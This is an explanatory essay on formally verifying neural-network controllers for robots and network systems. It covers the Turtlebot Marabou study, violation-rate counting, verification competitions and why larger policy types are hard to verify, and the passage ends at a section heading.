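A team that wants to do both verification and robot learning needs a robot and people who can keep it running, as well as a specification, a model of the motion and a network that a verifier can handle. Each half of the work probably does little to help the paper get past reviewers from the other field. This account is based on competition rules and published papers, not on what researchers have said about their choices. It can explain why the fields came to work on different problems, but it can't establish how many people would have worked on both if the rewards had been different.

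### The detour through computer networks

In these years, researchers found a practical use for DRL verification in internet traffic control rather than in robotics. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) presented whiRL, a tool from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. They applied it to three DRL policies proposed by other researchers: Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data; Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; and DeepRM, which schedules jobs in a computing cluster.

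The Jerusalem group chose these systems because they suited verification. Experts had hand-picked meaningful inputs, such as the share of packets lost and the delay of those that arrived. The networks could therefore be small, and researchers could write requirements in terms of the inputs. For example, Aurora should not slow down if the connection has been excellent.

The way Aurora's input changes between decisions was also fairly simple to describe. The input records Aurora's last few choices and their results. At each step the oldest entry drops out, the others move along by one place, and a new entry appears. The verifier can let the new entry take any value within a permitted range and require the rest to match the previous step, so it needs no physical model of the internet.

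The first version of whiRL used bounded model checking, which searches for violations within k steps of a starting state and cannot rule out later ones. Later that year, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented whiRL 2.0, which could also use k-induction to prove properties of runs of any length.

Suppose the requirement is that Aurora must eventually speed up if the connection stays excellent. The verifier looks for any k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which the connection is excellent and Aurora never speeds up. If there are none, Aurora must speed up at least once in every k consecutive steps with an excellent connection, however long it runs. If the verifier finds such a sequence, the result may be a false alarm, because Aurora might never reach the state where the sequence begins. The verifier then tries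 a larger k. Amir, Schapira and Katz used this method to prove properties of all three systems, whereas the first version had mostly been able to find violations.

Some of this also applies to robots. A liveness property of a wheeled robot, such as not turning back and forth forever, has the same form as the requirement that Aurora speed up. But robot learning was moving away from the features that made computer networks convenient to verify. A camera image consists of many pixels rather than a few quantities chosen by an expert, and when a robot moves, every pixel can change at once in a way that depends on the whole room.

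### The people and money in between

A few groups did work on both verification and robot learning. Katz had moved to Jerusalem by the time of whiRL, and he and Amir then joined the Verona roboticists for the Turtlebot study. Ivanov and Carpenter, two members of the Pennsylvania racing-car team, helped write ARCH-COMP reports in 2019 and 2021. Yet ARCH-COMP's 12 benchmarks for 2026 do not include the racing car, and the four tools that took part do not include Pennsylvania's Verisig.

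Public money for work on autonomous machines also supported researchers who ran a competition that mostly examines neural networks on their own. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists Assured Autonomy among its funders. This was a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, on the safety of machines that contain learned components. The acknowledgement does not show how much money was involved or what it paid for, so it is weak evidence about the programme's priorities.

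### The case for simple benchmarks

Defenders of the competitions can reply that simple, shared problems made the solvers fast, and the record of VNN-COMP gives them a good case. Brix and colleagues found that the networks and specifications grew larger and more complex in each of the first three years. Some of the original ACAS Xu queries took days and others never finished, while the 2026 rules allow 116 seconds for each. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the instances in the main track.

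Shared benchmarks also help new entrants. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, came second in the 2026 competition. It solved almost as many instances as the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Bak co-organises the competition and had written verifiers before, but thousands of ready-made test cases must have made the work much easier.

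Robotics has also benefited from this, without anyone first having to build a solver for robots. The Turtlebot study used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The verifier in whiRL 2.0 can be replaced, so a faster solver improves the tool directly.

The reply is less convincing for closed-loop verification, although tools there have also become faster. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on some problems. But the tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026 proved and refuted essentially the same instances of the same 12 benchmarks in both years. The docking spacecraft, one of the two benchmarks with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, remained unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attributed this to its safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. The tool JuliaReach could prove that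 the spacecraft obeys this rule only after the tool's developers halved the range of starting speeds.

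## What did verification find on a real navigation robot?

Amir and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to choose among Turtlebot policies. They had to express lidar readings, turns and collisions as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and how they did so affects what their results mean.

### The candidates

The team used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the long-term reward of each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. PPO also trains a second network to estimate future rewards and limits how much the policy changes in one update. The team ran each algorithm from 52 random starting points and kept the policy at five stages of training, which gave 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in total.

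The controllers had success rates of at least 96 per cent, which still allows up to one failure in 25, so a verifier could be expected to find faults.

The team also made the networks easy to verify. They started from an earlier navigation policy with 64 neurons per layer and five actions, reduced it to 16 neurons per layer and three actions, and found that the smaller policies did about as well.

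### Collisions in centimetres

Each step forward moves the robot 5 centimetres. The lidar sits at the robot's centre, and the robot's own body takes up the first 13.5 centimetres of each reading. If the lidar detects an obstacle less than 18.5 centimetres straight ahead, another step forward would therefore cause a collision.

There are three collision rules, for an obstacle straight ahead, 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. In each, the input condition P requires that:

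- the beam towards the obstacle reads between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres;
- the other six beams read between 20 centimetres and one metre, so the robot has room to turn;
- the robot has not yet reached the target, which may lie in any direction.

Q, as before, is that the network selects "forward".

Under these bounds, a policy could satisfy all three rules and still drive the robot into a wall. If the robot faces a wide, flat wall 20 centimetres away, no rule applies yet, so the policy may step forward, to 15 centimetres. The beams 30 degrees to either side now meet the wall at 15/cos 30° = 17.3 centimetres. This is below the 20 centimetres that P requires, so again no rule applies, and the next step forward hits the wall.

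The proofs are also weaker than they look because Marabou searched only for inputs on which "forward" outscored the other actions by a set margin. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so the team chose a margin for each that was larger than the top action's lead in 75 per cent of sampled decisions. But the robot carries out the highest-scoring action however small its lead. The violations Marabou found are therefore clear errors, but a policy that passed may still make the same error by a smaller margin. This means that at least 752 policies break a collision rule, and the true number may be higher.

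### Following a turn without a map

Verifying a property over several steps requires a rule that links each set of readings to the next. Without one, the verifier could allow cases in which a wall vanishes between two steps. After a step forward, the new readings depend on the shape of the room, and the robot has no map of it.

Turning in place is simpler because only the beams move. The team spaced the seven beams 30 degrees apart, the same angle as one turn, so after a right turn each beam points where its right-hand neighbour did. The readings l₁, …, l₇ become l₂, …, l₈, a sliding window in which only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the target's angle changes by 30 degrees.

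To check for a left-right loop, Marabou searched for eight distances and a target position for which the network outputs "right" given the first seven distances and "left" given the last seven. A full rotation involves only 12 directions, so 12 distances and two numbers for the target describe it, whereas 12 unconnected copies of the network would have 108 inputs.

Amir and colleagues say the loops are not just a product of matching the angles, because robots can get stuck in the same way when the angles differ. The more serious limitation is that the method covers only turns, so these queries would not detect other loops, such as a robot driving around a table forever.

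### Two policies out of 780

Checking each of the 780 policies against six properties took 4,680 queries. The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm violated each property. The number in brackets is how many queries got no answer.

| Property broken | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
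| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Left-right loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Full rotation to the left | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Full rotation to the right | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Only 28 policies passed all three collision checks: 24 trained with PPO, four with Reinforce and none with DDQN. Of these, 26 could get stuck turning in place. Two policies, both trained with PPO, passed every check, and the other 778 failed at least one.

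Overall, 9.6 per cent of queries timed out, but the rate was about 29 per cent for 12-step queries and more than half for DDQN's 12-step queries. Amir and colleagues report that 44.8 per cent of DDQN policies entered full rotations, but this counts only the queries that got an answer. Depending on the missing answers, the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 73 per cent.

Some of the flaws would be hard to guess from a success rate. When Reinforce policies got stuck in a full rotation, they turned right in 120 of 125 cases. Further training could also undo good behaviour. The team found 21 cases for DDQN, ten for Reinforce and one for PPO in which a policy provably avoided full rotations at one stage of training but not at a later one. A proof therefore applies only to the exact weights that were verified, and anyone who retrains a policy has to verify it again.

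### Safe but timid

A policy can avoid collisions by hardly moving, so the team also measured what they call bravery. They used Marabou to check whether the policy could ever choose "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead at a given distance and the robot able to move safely. They used binary search between 18 centimetres and one metre to find the shortest distance at which it could, to the nearest centimetre.

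One of the two surviving policies would move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 42 centimetres away, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 88 centimetres. This second policy could fail to reach a target near a wall.

SAT is the desired answer here because it means that the policy moves forward in at least one situation at that distance. But even the less cautious policy might not move forward in other situations with the same gap ahead.

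### Would an attack have been enough?

The gradient attack missed a third of the collision violations overall. It found 88 per cent of the violations for Reinforce, but only 58 per cent for PPO and 53 per cent for DDQN. The verifier found almost the same number of violations for Reinforce and DDQN policies, 761 and 765. The attack found 671 and 405, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that the Reinforce policies were much worse.

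This is good evidence for using a complete verifier when the networks are small enough, but it is weaker evidence against attacks in general, because the team tried only one. The Basic Iterative Method changes every input by a small fixed amount at each step, in the direction that most favours the wrong action. Each attack started at the centre of the permitted region and took 40 steps of 0.01, so no input could move by more than 0.4. The target angle can range from 0 to 1, but it started at 0.5, so the attacks could only test values between 0.1 and 0.9. More steps and several random starting points would probably have found more violations.

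### What the robot confirmed

The team published a video of the hardware runs, in which rejected policies collided and got stuck, but did not give the number of runs. They also did not report whether the two surviving policies crashed less often than the rejected ones, which a developer choosing a policy would most want to know.

It is also unclear how often the robot would get into such situations by itself. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can encounter any combination of readings. This is nearly true for a single moment, since someone could place seven thin posts at the required distances. But real rooms have continuous walls, so neighbouring readings are usually related, while P lets them vary independently. The policy would also have to steer the robot into such a situation. If the robot always turns away from obstacles half a metre ahead, it may never end up 15 centimetres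 from one, and its behaviour at that distance may not matter.

### Measuring how much is unsafe

A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, not how often it happens. It also gives no way to rank 752 policies that each have at least one. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), had already proposed measuring the violation rate, which is one minus the safe rate:

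violation rate = size of {x : P(x) and Q(N(x))} / size of {x : P(x)}

Their tool, ProVe, splits the region into boxes as their 2020 sampling method did, but its bounds on each action's score always contain the true scores. If the forbidden action always scores below some other action, the box is safe. If the forbidden action always scores above all the others, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise, ProVe keeps splitting the box until it reaches a chosen resolution.

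The violation rate seems to measure something useful. In a test on aircraft collision avoidance, Corsi and colleagues compared six networks that had earned the same reward. Two rules applied: never turn left towards a nearby aircraft, and never turn right towards one. Across the networks, as the violation rate fell from about 50 to about 5 per cent, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers estimated collisions by comparing each network's advice with the correct advice in a set of dangerous encounters, not by simulating flights.

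Calculating the rate exactly takes a great deal of computation. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the counting class #P. Their exact counter took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs. It had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs, and the Turtlebot policy has nine.

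They therefore also built CountingProVe, which estimates the rate from a small piece of the region. It samples violations, cuts the region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the violations in the remaining piece can be counted exactly. After s cuts, each violation has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of remaining, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts were uneven.

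A single estimate may still be far too high, so the program divides it by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the reduced estimate exceeds the true value with probability at most 2^(−β). The program then takes the smallest of t independent estimates. This is too high only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt), or less than 1 per cent with β = 0.02 and t = 350. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit for the violation rate.

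For a network with ten inputs, CountingProVe placed the violation rate between 74.3 and 77.2 per cent after five hours. The method is less informative for networks that rarely err. For one ACAS Xu network, it gave a range of 0.45 to 5.01 per cent, an elevenfold difference.

The location of unsafe inputs can matter as much as their share, for instance when building a shield. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that lists safe boxes of inputs and, at a stated confidence, bounds the share of each box that may still be unsafe.

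### Why the rate is not a probability of crashing

The actual probability of failure can exceed the violation rate, because the rate gives every input in P equal weight, while a robot meets some inputs constantly and others never. If only 1 per cent of the region is unsafe, but this includes the readings at a doorway that the robot passes on every trip, the robot could crash on every trip. Corsi and colleagues call the rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure, which is wrong in general. Their evidence is a pole-balancing example in which the violations lay in states that the system rarely visited.

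Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later tested whether counterexamples lead to crashes once the robot is moving. They trained five PPO policies for a simulated TurtleBot 4. Between 0.8 and 2.8 per cent of the input region was unsafe. The policies collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 17 to 23 per cent of runs that began near their own counterexamples.

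To check whether these were just difficult places to start, the team started the other four policies near the first policy's counterexamples. Those policies collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, so the weak spots were specific to the individual policy. This is the best evidence here that step-wise counterexamples matter for whole runs, although about four in five runs that began near a policy's own counterexamples still ended without a collision. It doesn't show how often a policy reaches such places from an ordinary start.

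### Other ways to get a good policy

Training 780 policies to keep two is wasteful, and another team might end up with none. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) instead built rules against unwanted behaviour into the training of the same robot. They wrote three short programs specifying that the robot must not turn back and forth, turn more than 180 degrees, or turn away from a target straight ahead when the path to it is clear. The training algorithm had to keep the number of violations low.

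They then verified 60 ordinary policies and 60 trained with the rules. All 60 ordinary policies could turn back and forth. Marabou proved that 38 of the policies trained with the rules never would, but the other 22 still could, so training with a rule does not replace verification. The average success rate was also higher for the policies trained with the rules, at about 95 per cent compared with 87 per cent. None of the three rules concerned collisions.

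Another method needs no rule about good behaviour. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues assumed that independently trained networks tend to agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. They used a verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair of networks over a set of unfamiliar inputs, and repeatedly removed the networks that disagreed most with the others. In a pole-balancing task with a longer track than in training, this reduced 16 policies to three, all of which were among the five that did well on the longer track. The team did not test the method on a robot, and it would fail if most of the networks had learned the same mistake.

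### What the Turtlebot study left out

The obstacles did not move. A person who walks towards the robot can close an 18-centimetre gap before its next decision, and no rule accounted for this. Amir and colleagues named moving objects and policies with memory as future work.

The robot also had only three possible actions, each with a fixed effect. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with policies that choose their own speed, using rules that compare the chosen speed with the free distance ahead. The paper says it cannot guarantee the robot's absolute safety in this setting, so it uses a list of constraints instead.

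The networks were very small, with 32 hidden neurons. Larger networks are harder to check and may also have more flaws. In the TurtleBot 4 experiments, Corsi and colleagues found an average unsafe share of 1.7 per cent for policies with two layers of 32 neurons and 4.6 per cent for those with six layers of 256. Each average covers only the four best policies of that size.

Finally, none of the queries tested whether the robot would arrive safely. A robot whose policy obeyed every rule could still hit something it never detected. At 15 centimetres, neighbouring beams are almost 8 centimetres apart, so if each reading comes from a single narrow beam, a chair leg can stand between two of them, directly in the robot's path.

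## Are robot policies too large for today's verifiers?

Some robot policies are far too large for today's verifiers. A vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest network listed for the 2026 verification competition has 138 million. But many policies that control real machines have fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu aircraft network, and three tools can now prove or disprove every ACAS Xu property in the competition. For these smaller policies, size is unlikely to be the main obstacle. How hard a property is to prove also depends on how many inputs can vary and how widely, how many decisions the property covers, and what kinds of layers the network has.

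### Why the worst case is exponential

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so the 32 units of a Turtlebot policy have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off.

Verifiers skip most combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

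One of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, SAT ReLU, shows the connection by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then check the clause:

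ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

This term equals 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Adding the terms for all the clauses gives a network whose output is 0 exactly when every clause holds, and a few more units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that searches for an input with output 0 is therefore solving the puzzle.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular robot policy is hard to verify. A trained network may be easier than the worst case because most of its units may be irrelevant to the property being verified.

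### Bounds first, then splits

Most of the best verifiers combine two techniques, which the small network from the first section can illustrate:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The question was whether y can reach 0.6 when x lies between 0 and 1. Bound propagation, which computes a range for each layer from the range of the layer before, shows only that y is at most 1. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. Splitting at x = 0.5 shows that y is at most 0.5 on each half, so it cannot reach 0.6. If one half had been inconclusive, the verifier would have split it again.

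Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Everett describes a method called CROWN, which encloses the network's output between linear functions of the input. To do this, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For any z between −0.5 and 0.5, which is the range of both ReLU inputs here, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25. In the small network, this gives:

- ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.25 = 0.5x
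- ReLU(0.5 − x) ≤ 0.5(0.5 − x) + 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.5x

The two bounds add up to 0.5 for every x, which proves the property in one pass. Unlike plain intervals, the lines capture how one term falls as the other rises.

Larger networks usually need splitting as well. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds of this kind without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same software library for its bounds but adds splitting and other refinements, and it proved 1,982. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Some of the difference may come from hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

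### What makes a proof expensive

More units can mean more splits, but only unstable units can need them. A unit is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region the property covers. Both units in the small network are unstable when x ranges from 0 to 1, but stable when x ranges only from 0 to 0.25, where the network's graph is a straight line. The ReluSplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify by turning stable units into unstable ones.

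The number of units still matters. Konstantin Kaulen, who built SuperSimple, also used α,β-CROWN to check two image classifiers that differed in layer width, on 10,000 images each with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 658 images for the narrower network and 1,433 for the wider one.

A wider input region leaves fewer units stable and makes the bounds looser. If z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the upper line is 0.25 above the true value of ReLU at z = 0. If z ranges from −5 to 5, it is 2.5 above. Splitting the region tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input range into ten gives 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and a billion for the nine inputs of the Turtlebot. Verifiers can instead split on whether individual ReLUs are on or off, but then they again face the many combinations of on and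 off units.

Training can offset some of this. Kaulen's other classifiers for the same images had to tolerate pixel changes four times as large, yet only 1.3 per cent of their checks timed out. Their training aimed to make bounds tight for changes of that size. It also made them less accurate, at about 57 per cent compared with about 84 per cent. The lower accuracy may have reduced timeouts too, because a verifier can dismiss an image at once if the network misclassifies it.

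Verifying a property over several decisions requires a copy of the network for each decision, which multiplies the number of units. For the Turtlebot, going from one decision to twelve raises the number of units from 32 to 384 and the number of on-off combinations from 4.3 billion to about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. A verifier never has to try every combination, because many constraints link the copies. But twelve decisions are very few for many robots. For a walking robot with a 224-unit policy that decides 50 times a second, verifying one second of walking involves 11,200 units.

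Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to internet traffic control. This method avoids chaining together every decision in a run, provided that a short sequence of decisions is enough to prove the property. Reachability analysis avoids the chain by handling one decision at a time. Its computation grows much more slowly with the number of steps than chaining does, but the errors in its bounds accumulate, so tools often begin with a very small set of starting states.

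One benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues is a simple car whose controller has a single layer of 500 neurons. The car must reach a target area within ten seconds, during which the controller makes 50 decisions. At the start, the car's two coordinates may each vary by 0.05, and its heading and speed by 0.01. These ranges form a small box of starting states, and about 25 million such boxes would be needed to cover a square with sides of 1, every heading and a speed range of 1. A tool might be able to handle larger boxes, but a proof for one box of this size covers very little of what a car could encounter.

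Finally, some layers are harder to bound than others. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a verifier can represent it exactly after one split. Many policies instead use smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve. Each piece of a split curve is still curved, so more splits tighten the bounds but never make them exact. Layers that multiply two varying quantities are also difficult. If x lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x × x between −1 and 1, although a square can't be negative.

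### What verifiers manage today

The 2026 competition results suggest that a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The table shows the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved in each of six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% |
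| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Networks for computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% |
| Networks that generate images of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The smallest networks were not the easiest to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the quadrotor properties. The image-generating networks are up to 18 times as large as the largest classifier in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, each over a small range.

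Verifiers can also handle a wide region if there are few inputs. The safety certificates must hold throughout a bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions in these tasks, and three tools solved all 12 instances.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the benchmarks differ in training methods, properties and time limits. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that a simple method could verify, which makes classifiers look harder to verify than they would on ordinary images.

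Marzari and colleagues found larger differences between verification tools on policies trained by reinforcement learning than on one of the ACAS Xu properties. Tools based on bound propagation consistently took less time than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

Marzari and colleagues also compare methods that list the unsafe inputs instead of stopping at the first one. VCAS, in the table below, is a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. In Dubins rejoin, an aircraft has to return to a formation.

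| Method | VCAS: time | VCAS: unsafe region found | Dubins rejoin: time | Dubins rejoin: unsafe region found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6,352 s | 100% | not given | not given |
| PREMAP | 12.8 s | 90.8% | 656 s | 78.7% |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 s | 90.5% | 260 s | 85.0% |
| RF-ProVe | 0.3 s | 90.5% | 66 s | 90.1% |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method, and RF-ProVe about 21,000 times as fast. But all three faster methods missed more than 9 per cent of the unsafe region, and on pole balancing and a simulated lander they missed about a quarter of it. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also give only probabilistic guarantees and had approximation errors of up to 0.5 per cent, while PREMAP had no approximation errors.

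A list that is 90 per cent complete is good enough for choosing where to collect more training data, but a shield that relied on it would let through unsafe actions in the missing tenth.

### How large real policies are

The policies in the next table all ran on physical robots. Siekmann and colleagues published a walking policy for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in 2021. Levine and colleagues trained a policy in 2016 that turns camera images directly into joint torques for a robot arm. Octo and OpenVLA, both from 2024, are general-purpose models for robot arms that learned from recorded demonstrations. The figures for Rudin and colleagues' policy come from the code they released.

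| Policy | Inputs | Size | Type of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot 3, Amir and colleagues | 9 numbers | 32 units | ReLU |
| Racing car, Ivanov and colleagues | 21 or more lidar distances | 128 or 256 units | tanh |
| Racing drone, Kaufmann and colleagues | 31 numbers | 256 units | Leaky ReLU |
| Four-legged robot on flat ground, Rudin and colleagues | 48 numbers | 224 units | ELU |
| Cassie, Siekmann and colleagues | Body and joint measurements, commands | 256 units | LSTM, with memory |
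| Robot arm, Levine and colleagues | Camera image and joint measurements | 92,000 parameters | Convolutions, softmax |
| Octo | Camera images and an instruction | 27 or 93 million parameters | Transformer with diffusion |
| OpenVLA | Camera image and an instruction | 7 billion parameters | Transformer |

The drone policy that beat human champions has fewer than the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Its activation function, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of turning them into zero, so the function still consists of two straight pieces. The four-legged robot's policy is even smaller, although its ELU units are curved below zero. Neither policy has too many units for a verifier to check single decisions.

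Their inputs are more of a problem. Cutting each input range in half gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu but more than two billion for the drone. A verifier can avoid most of these splits if the ranges are narrow, as in a check for robustness to a little sensor noise. But a safety rule such as "never fly towards the gate's frame" has to hold across wide ranges of positions, speeds and orientations. A safe flight also depends on all of the drone's decisions, and it makes 100 a second.

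For the racing car, the sensor and the feedback loop limited verification well before the network's size did. Ivanov and colleagues reported that verification could handle around 40 lidar beams, while a typical scan has 1,081. The steering network was small, but each extra beam added an input to it and more geometry to the model of the hallway.

Parameter counts can be misleading for camera policies. The arm's network has 92,000 parameters, far fewer than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in a 240 × 240 image, which produces about 1.7 million ReLU units. The image itself consists of 172,800 numbers.

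One way to reduce the inputs is to replace the camera with a network that generates its images, as the aircraft taxiing benchmark does. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and its output goes straight into the controller. A verifier has to consider only these four inputs instead of every pixel. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so the controller remains unchecked on images with shadows or puddles that the generator can't reproduce.

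### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one decision to the next. Robots use this memory to estimate things they can't measure directly, such as how slippery the ground is. The same sensor readings can lead to different actions, depending on what happened earlier.

Cassie's policy has as many units as the drone's, but it also has a hidden state of 512 numbers. Its two LSTM layers (a common type of recurrent layer) have 128 units each, and every unit stores two numbers. A proof about one decision has to cover every combination of these numbers that a real walk could produce.

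Nobody knows exactly which combinations of stored values can occur. Suppose a policy stores a robot's distances from the left and right walls of a two-metre-wide corridor, which always add up to two metres. A verifier given only the range of each distance, zero to two metres, must also consider the case where both are zero. It may report a violation there, even though that case is impossible because the corridor would have no width.

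Marzari and colleagues call this a central open problem. Most existing methods analyze a fixed number of consecutive decisions under small changes to the inputs. This shows whether the policy withstands noise over that period, but not what it might do after a longer history. In 2021, Carr and colleagues proposed converting the network into a finite-state machine, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. Even if each of the 512 numbers in Cassie's memory had only two possible values, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ states. Other methods use reachability analysis and require a model of how the robot's surroundings behave.

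The competitions give toolmakers little reason to work on recurrent networks. All the controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 are feedforward networks, which have no memory. In VNN-COMP 2026, none of the 25 benchmarks with a listed network type is recurrent, although several of the tools support recurrent layers.

A designer can avoid a hidden state by giving the policy its last few observations as inputs, as Aurora does for internet traffic. Everything the policy remembers is then an explicit input. But ten observations of 31 numbers each make 310 inputs, so the difficulty shifts from the hidden state to the number of dimensions in the input region.

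### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are hard to verify for a different reason. Their attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on that input. A function called softmax then uses exponentials and division to turn the results into weights that add up to one. Neither step is made up of straight pieces. Marzari and colleagues add that a transformer can take in a history of varying length, which makes it unclear what set of histories a proof should cover. Only one entry in their table of methods handles transformers, and it is the only one they mark as not ready for reinforcement learning.

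VNN-COMP has included a transformer benchmark since 2023, but it uses image classifiers made small enough to verify. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while OpenVLA has about 90,000 times as many. The designers also replaced the usual normalisation layers with a simpler kind. The classifiers label only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

Research on larger transformers continues. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) works on tightening bounds that are too loose. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, under very small changes to the numbers that represent the text.

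The GPT-2 results are not strict proofs, because the method uses the network's derivatives to estimate how far its output can move, then applies a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, random sampling and gradient attacks found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. At a perturbation of 0.002, the larger factor reduced the share of certified cases from 54 to 40 per cent. The results are useful evidence about robustness, but sampling can miss errors, as the Turtlebot attack did.

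### Diffusion policies and very large models

A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes through a network until they form a sequence of movements. For a verifier, these passes are like several time steps inside a single decision. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of running large models on robots, reports that simple versions of these policies often make only one or two decisions a second on a robot's own computer.

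The random starting numbers also complicate the specification. A developer can require the policy to be safe for every possible starting value, which adds inputs, or accept a small probability of failure, which calls for a different kind of proof. Verifiers handle the competition's image-generating networks well, but those networks have only four random inputs each, while a diffusion policy that plans 16 movements of a seven-joint arm starts with 112.

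Neither the survey by Marzari and colleagues nor the VNN-COMP benchmarks with a listed network type include a diffusion policy. Work to speed up these policies may also make them easier to verify. According to Grover and colleagues, a method called OneDP compresses a diffusion policy's repeated passes through its network into one, which raised the rate from about 1.5 to more than 60 decisions a second. A verifier would then have to analyze only one pass, though the network would still be large.

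The common explanation, that the policies are too large to verify, is right for vision-language-action models. OpenVLA needs about 14 gigabytes of memory to store its parameters, and even the simplest bound propagation has to keep two numbers, a lower and an upper bound, where ordinary use needs one. The model also produces each movement as a sequence of seven symbols, each of which requires a pass through the network. It combines nearly every difficulty in this section, including camera images, attention layers and repeated passes. A developer who wants a proof for such a robot would have to verify something much smaller, such as a separate network that can stop the arm.

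## Why is it hard to write down what a robot must do?

Even with a small network and a fast verifier, a developer has to state the property to prove. The property has to be about the network's inputs and outputs, but people express safety requirements in terms of the world, such as "do not hit a person". Somebody has to translate the requirement into a property of the network, and each step of the translation adds an assumption that the proof depends on.

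### From "do not hit a person" to a formula

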